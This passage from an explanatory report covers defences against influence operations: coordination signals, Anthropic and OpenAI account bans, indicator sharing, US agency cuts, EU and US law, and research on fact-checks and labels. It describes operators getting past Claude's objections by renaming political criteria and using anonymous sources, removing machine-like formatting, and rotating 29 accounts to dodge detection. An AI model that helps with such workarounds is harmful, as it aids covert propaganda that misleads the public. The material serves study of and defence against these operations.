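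Social engineering is about as hard to stop at the model as propaganda, but it can be easier to stop later. The fake supplier's email was as ordinary as the newspaper articles, so a filter on the chatbot would have had the same trouble recognising it. But the £38,000 had to go through the water company's accounts department, where a rule about phoning suppliers could have stopped it, whereas the story about the wells could spread through anyone who believed it.

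## Defences outside the model against influence operations

The thirty articles about the reservoir may read like ordinary journalism, but the fake newspaper leaves other traces. Someone registered its web address, rented its server and opened the social media accounts that link to it. Investigators can use these traces to find the operation, and companies can then close its accounts. Laws can require platforms to limit how far the material spreads, and fact-checks and warnings can help the readers it still reaches.

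### Signs of coordination

Investigators look for websites or accounts that claim to be independent but act together. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example from Anthropic's cases | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | GTG-54002 ran about 70 "independent" news sites from a single hosting set-up | A newspaper chain uses one host |
| Account creation | Most of the 250 accounts that promoted those sites dated from June and July 2025 | A big news event brings in new users |
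| Timing | The sites published almost identical articles within three minutes | Several papers print the same agency report |
| Reused templates | GTG-54004 used one template for tweets about Kenyan politicians and shops | A marketing agency has several honest clients |
| Matching posts | On 4 June 2026, accounts in the Emirati operation posted near-identical graphics under one hashtag | Supporters share a campaign's official poster |

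A person's behaviour can change the odds that they are a covert operator far more than the text of a request usually does. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and three signs are each 50 times as common among covert networks as among honest ones. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 125,000, to about 12.5 to 1 in favour of a covert operation. If they all have the same cause, such as a web agency that builds every client's site the same way, they count as one sign, and the odds are only about 1 to 200.

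Investigators also have to show that the network hides who runs it, because coordination alone isn't deceptive. Newspaper chains coordinate too, but they name their owners. GTG-54002 published its articles under the names of invented reporters.

Conduct is also harder to disguise than text. A model can reword an article for almost nothing, but hosting 70 sites separately costs money, and accounts that look old take time to prepare. Investigators who judge conduct don't have to decide which political opinions are acceptable.

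### From a tip to a ban in the Central African Republic

The investigation of GTG-04001 began with a tip to Anthropic from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate the Wagner Group. All Eyes on Wagner had traced Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui, Central African Republic, to Wagner, which created it in 2017.

The tip prompted an internal review, which led to the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui. Most of the radio material looked like the work of a local journalist, so the scripts alone might not have exposed the operation. The user's other requests were more revealing, and included employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and talking points against France. The user reused templates and standing instructions, which suggested that most of the planning happened elsewhere. The user also told Claude to remove formatting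 that might make the bulletins look machine-written.

The outside researchers' reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, the influence network that began as part of Wagner, and concluded that the user was probably its local media coordinator. Anthropic then banned the account and the organisation behind it, and built automated detectors for similar behaviour.

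The outside researchers knew about the station and its owners but couldn't see the drafts, while Anthropic could see them but might not have known whose they were. Still, only two of the nine influence investigations in Anthropic's September 2026 report began with outside tips. The company credits the other seven to its own detectors and investigations.

The operation lost a writing tool in the ban but kept its radio station. Wagner had set up the station five years before ChatGPT's release, so it can evidently run without a chatbot. The operators also had access to the national broadcaster, which gave them airtime in exchange for places on a Russian state media group's training course for journalists. Anthropic doesn't report whether the broadcasts changed after the ban.

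Claude's objections before the ban had mixed results. When it pointed out that a scheme for scoring staff was political, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores. When it refused to name real people as militants, the user switched to anonymous sources. That switch may have protected someone, since security forces can't easily arrest a person the story doesn't name.

### Operators who come back

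The Bangladeshi operator behind GTG-54006 rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 300 false stories, or about ten per account. Each run of the operation's program made three stories, so an average account needed only three or four runs. A detector that judges each account separately has little evidence in such a case, so detection has to identify different accounts that are doing the same thing.

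Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built detectors for the operation's behaviour. The program's fixed batch sizes would be easy to recognise. The operator could change them, but would first have to guess which pattern had exposed the operation.

A Russian operation called "Stop News" came back after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024 and banned its accounts. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the operators were again using ChatGPT to write for the same fake news outlets, aimed at Africa and the UK. They now made far fewer images and more scripts for short videos. For the most elaborate videos, they had ChatGPT write instructions for another company's video generator, which OpenAI couldn't identify.

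The fall in the number of images suggests that exposure changed the operators' methods, though it did not stop them. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, noticed the same fall after Meta and OpenAI published reports on the operation.

The revived operation had a small audience. Its main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts got more than four reposts. A related YouTube channel did better, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, though OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos more widely.

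The operation's audience was probably small before the ban too, so its small audience afterwards should not be credited to the ban. OpenAI had first put the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites appeared to be its partners. VIGINUM and other researchers then found that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those sites to add material without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI now considers Category Two more appropriate.

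An operator banned by one AI company can switch to another or run an open model on a private computer. Social networks and hosting companies can still see how the operation behaves, whichever model wrote its articles.

### Sharing what each investigator knows

Companies and researchers share indicators, which are details others can search for, such as account names and web addresses. For GTG-54002, Anthropic published an identifier from the shared hosting set-up that tied the whole network to one account. This identifier is likely to stay useful longer than an account name, because an operator can replace an account name in minutes but needs more time to move 70 sites.

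Sharing indicators can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly lists a genuine residents' group as a front, several others may ban it on the same evidence. Each company should therefore treat an indicator as a reason to investigate. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic ran its own investigation after OpenAI's tip.

US government offices used to take part in this exchange. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force occasionally gave social networks information, according to Lawfare. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the task force in February 2025. NPR (2025) reported that her order cited more pressing priorities and the risk of "further weaponization". At about the same time, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) put its foreign disinformation staff on leave.

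In December 2024, Congress failed to renew funding for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda. Defense One (2025) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025. Later that year, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, reduced the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved its functions to other intelligence units. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *What Just Happened* calls that center the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign states' interference.

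According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, from Gabbard's office, the government reduced the center mainly because other units already monitored foreign influence and the previous administration had used the center to justify censoring its opponents. It says that a predecessor of the center coordinated with Twitter shortly before the company removed a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop in 2020. Rubio also accused the Global Engagement Center of censorship. Its officials denied this, and Defense One says there is no evidence for it.

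The concern about pressure is reasonable in principle, because a company may feel obliged to act when an intelligence agency contacts it, even if the agency only offers information. Agencies could reduce this pressure by sharing only account details and evidence of foreign control, and by later publishing what they shared. Closing the offices ended both the pressure and the warnings.

By the 2026 midterms, the argument that the work was redundant seemed more plausible for monitoring foreign influence than for warning election officials about it. CNN, quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), reported that intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but that cuts had impaired their ability to warn election officials. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta,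 2026) reported that cooperation with industry had weakened too. In 2024, CISA ran an election war room to exchange information with state and local officials. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026), expected the agency to be largely absent on election day in 2026.

Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, report that the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could lead to 900 more layoffs.

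### European duties on platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections. The duty concerns how a service works, including what it recommends, so a regulator can enforce it without ruling on each post. The Act also requires platforms to protect freedom of expression.

The European Commission published election guidelines in 2024 and proposed an update on 10 November 2026. Its *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* says the draft covers information manipulation, safer recommender systems, AI and the protection of candidates. The consultation closed on 23 November. The final version had not appeared by 2 December, according to that day's edition of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026).

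Enforcement is uneven. Before Spain's general election on 29 November, the national regulator lacked the powers to press platforms to act. Unfounded claims of electoral fraud made up about a quarter of the disinformation that Spanish fact-checkers debunked around the vote. The 4 November edition of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) describes the Commission's own enforcement as understaffed. It also reports that a Romanian group found 437 political advertisements on Facebook pages, although Meta had banned such advertising in the EU. Only 21 (about 5%) had a political label.

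France's media regulator, Arcom, ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block accounts belonging to Russian media and individuals under EU sanctions, after the companies had ignored its letters or only stopped the accounts from earning money. Arcom didn't have to prove that any post was false, because the sanctions depend on who is publishing. They are hard to enforce against a hidden publisher, because someone must first connect the account to the sanctioned organisation.

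Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and that providers mark generated content so that software can recognise it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest, must disclose that it was made with AI. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act's original timetable applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to add the marking.

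The exception for edited text makes sense for newspapers, which would otherwise have to label any article that a reporter had polished with a chatbot. But it could also cover a column by a freelancer who doesn't exist, if an editor had checked it. Covert operators are unlikely to label their own work anyway.

### Free speech and American deepfake laws

American states have tried to regulate deceptive political content directly, but the First Amendment gives political speech strong protection. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports a similar decision in September 2026. Montana prohibits using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position in campaign advertising. Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing the law against Dan Bartel, a former Republican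 legislator, and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates.

The decision protects only Bartel and the committee and does not strike down the law, which MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes as "likely" unconstitutional. The law also requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI content.

A federal appeals court ruled just as narrowly in August on a Minnesota election misinformation law, which isn't a deepfake law. Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026) reports that the court exempted one group, the Minnesota Voters Alliance, from the law before the midterms.

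The people who win these cases are Americans speaking under their own names, whereas an influence operation hides its sponsor. A law requiring disclosure of foreign sponsors fits the problem better because a court doesn't have to decide whether the message is true. The US has such a law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, but a February 2025 Justice Department order limited criminal charges under it to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Disclosure laws can also do little about an unidentified operator in another country.

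### Fact-checks and labels

Fact-checks reduce belief in false claims among people who read them. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the UK. They randomly assigned participants to see a false claim, the claim followed by a fact-check, or neither. The fact-checks lowered belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The false claims alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points.

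The trial guaranteed that people saw the correction, but outside an experiment, readers of a false story may never see it. If a fact-check reaches one in twenty of them, its average effect across all readers falls from 0.59 points to about 0.03.

A warning label solves part of the reach problem because it appears on the post itself. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, showed Americans false headlines with and without labels. About 29% considered an unlabelled false headline accurate, compared with 19% for one labelled "Disputed" and 16% for one labelled "Rated false". However, somebody has to check a story before labelling it.

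A label that says only "AI-generated" is easier to apply but tells the reader less. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that the label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, by about a third as much as a "false" label did. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points out of 100, and telling people that an AI had written the messages made no clear difference.

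These results are compatible. A reader may doubt a headline from a machine because they have to take a headline on trust, but still accept an argument from a machine if it seems sound.

### Warnings in advance and lessons in media literacy

An advance warning, or "prebunk", shows people a manipulation technique before they meet it, so it doesn't depend on a fact-checker having seen the particular story. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as emotional language and false choices (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). They ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and gave 22,632 users a one-question test. People who had seen a video within the previous day recognised the technique about 5 percentage points more often than a control group.

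The setting was realistic, since people could ignore the advertisement. But people who recognise a technique in a test may still believe a false claim, and the field test didn't show how long the improvement lasted. A calm, well-written column published under a false name may also use none of these techniques.

Media literacy lessons teach people to check sources, dates and evidence. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, tested a short list of tips that Facebook had published. They measured discernment, the gap between people's accuracy ratings for mainstream headlines and for false ones. The tips widened this gap by 26.5% in an American sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated Indian one. Some of the improvement lasted several weeks in the United States but not in India.

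The tips had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India, where far fewer people used social media. Written tips may therefore be least effective for the people targeted by operations like GTG-54006, which aimed its invented news at rural Bangladeshis with limited literacy.

### When people stop believing true news

Measures against misinformation can also make people doubt true information. Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with several measures, including fact-checking and media literacy, in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

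Even a small loss of trust in true news can outweigh the benefit of warning people about false news, because most people see far more true news than false. Suppose someone reads 95 true headlines and 5 false ones. If a warning lowers the chance of believing each false headline by 10 percentage points, the reader believes 0.5 fewer false headlines on average. If it also lowers the chance of believing each true one by 2 points, the reader believes 1.9 fewer true ones.

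This calculation counts all headlines equally, but one false report that polling stations have closed may do more harm than doubts about several true stories. The calculation is still a good reason to prefer labels on specific false claims to a general warning, and to measure belief in true news in every trial.

### Production, reach and belief

A defence can reduce how much content an influence operation produces, how many people see that content, or how many believe it. The table gives the evidence for each defence.

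| Measure | Mainly affects | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bans by AI companies | Production | Stop News changed its methods but returned within a year |
| Sharing indicators | Production and reach | A tip from OpenAI led to the ban on the Kenyan operator, with no measure of what the ban prevented |
| Removal by social networks | Reach | X suspended the account behind the Talarico video, but only after more than 850,000 views |
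| Duties under the Digital Services Act | Reach | No measured effect on audiences, and patchy enforcement |
| "AI-generated" labels | Belief | Slightly lower belief in headlines, true or false, and no clear effect on persuasion |
| Fact-checks | Belief | At least 0.59 points out of 5, mostly still detectable after two weeks |
| "Rated false" labels | Belief | About 13 percentage points fewer people believed a false headline |
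| Advance warnings | Recognising manipulation | About 5 percentage points within a day |
| Media literacy tips | Telling true news from false | 26.5% better in the US, with no effect in rural northern India |

The evidence is strongest for measures that target people's beliefs, partly because researchers can randomly assign people to read a fact-check. Bans on influence operations are not randomly assigned, which makes them harder to evaluate but doesn't show that they work less well. A ban that stops an operation before it publishes anything protects everyone who would have seen its content, including people who never read fact-checks.

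Researchers could better measure the effect of bans by counting an operation's daily articles before and after an AI company bans its accounts. Wack and colleagues used a similar method to show that DC Weekly's output rose after it adopted GPT-3. If output falls sharply after a ban and stays low, while similar operations that kept their accounts publish as much as before, the ban probably caused the fall. If output recovers within a week, the operators have probably found another model. AI companies would need to publish the exact dates of their bans and the web addresses involved, and social networks would need to release view counts to show whether the audience fell too.
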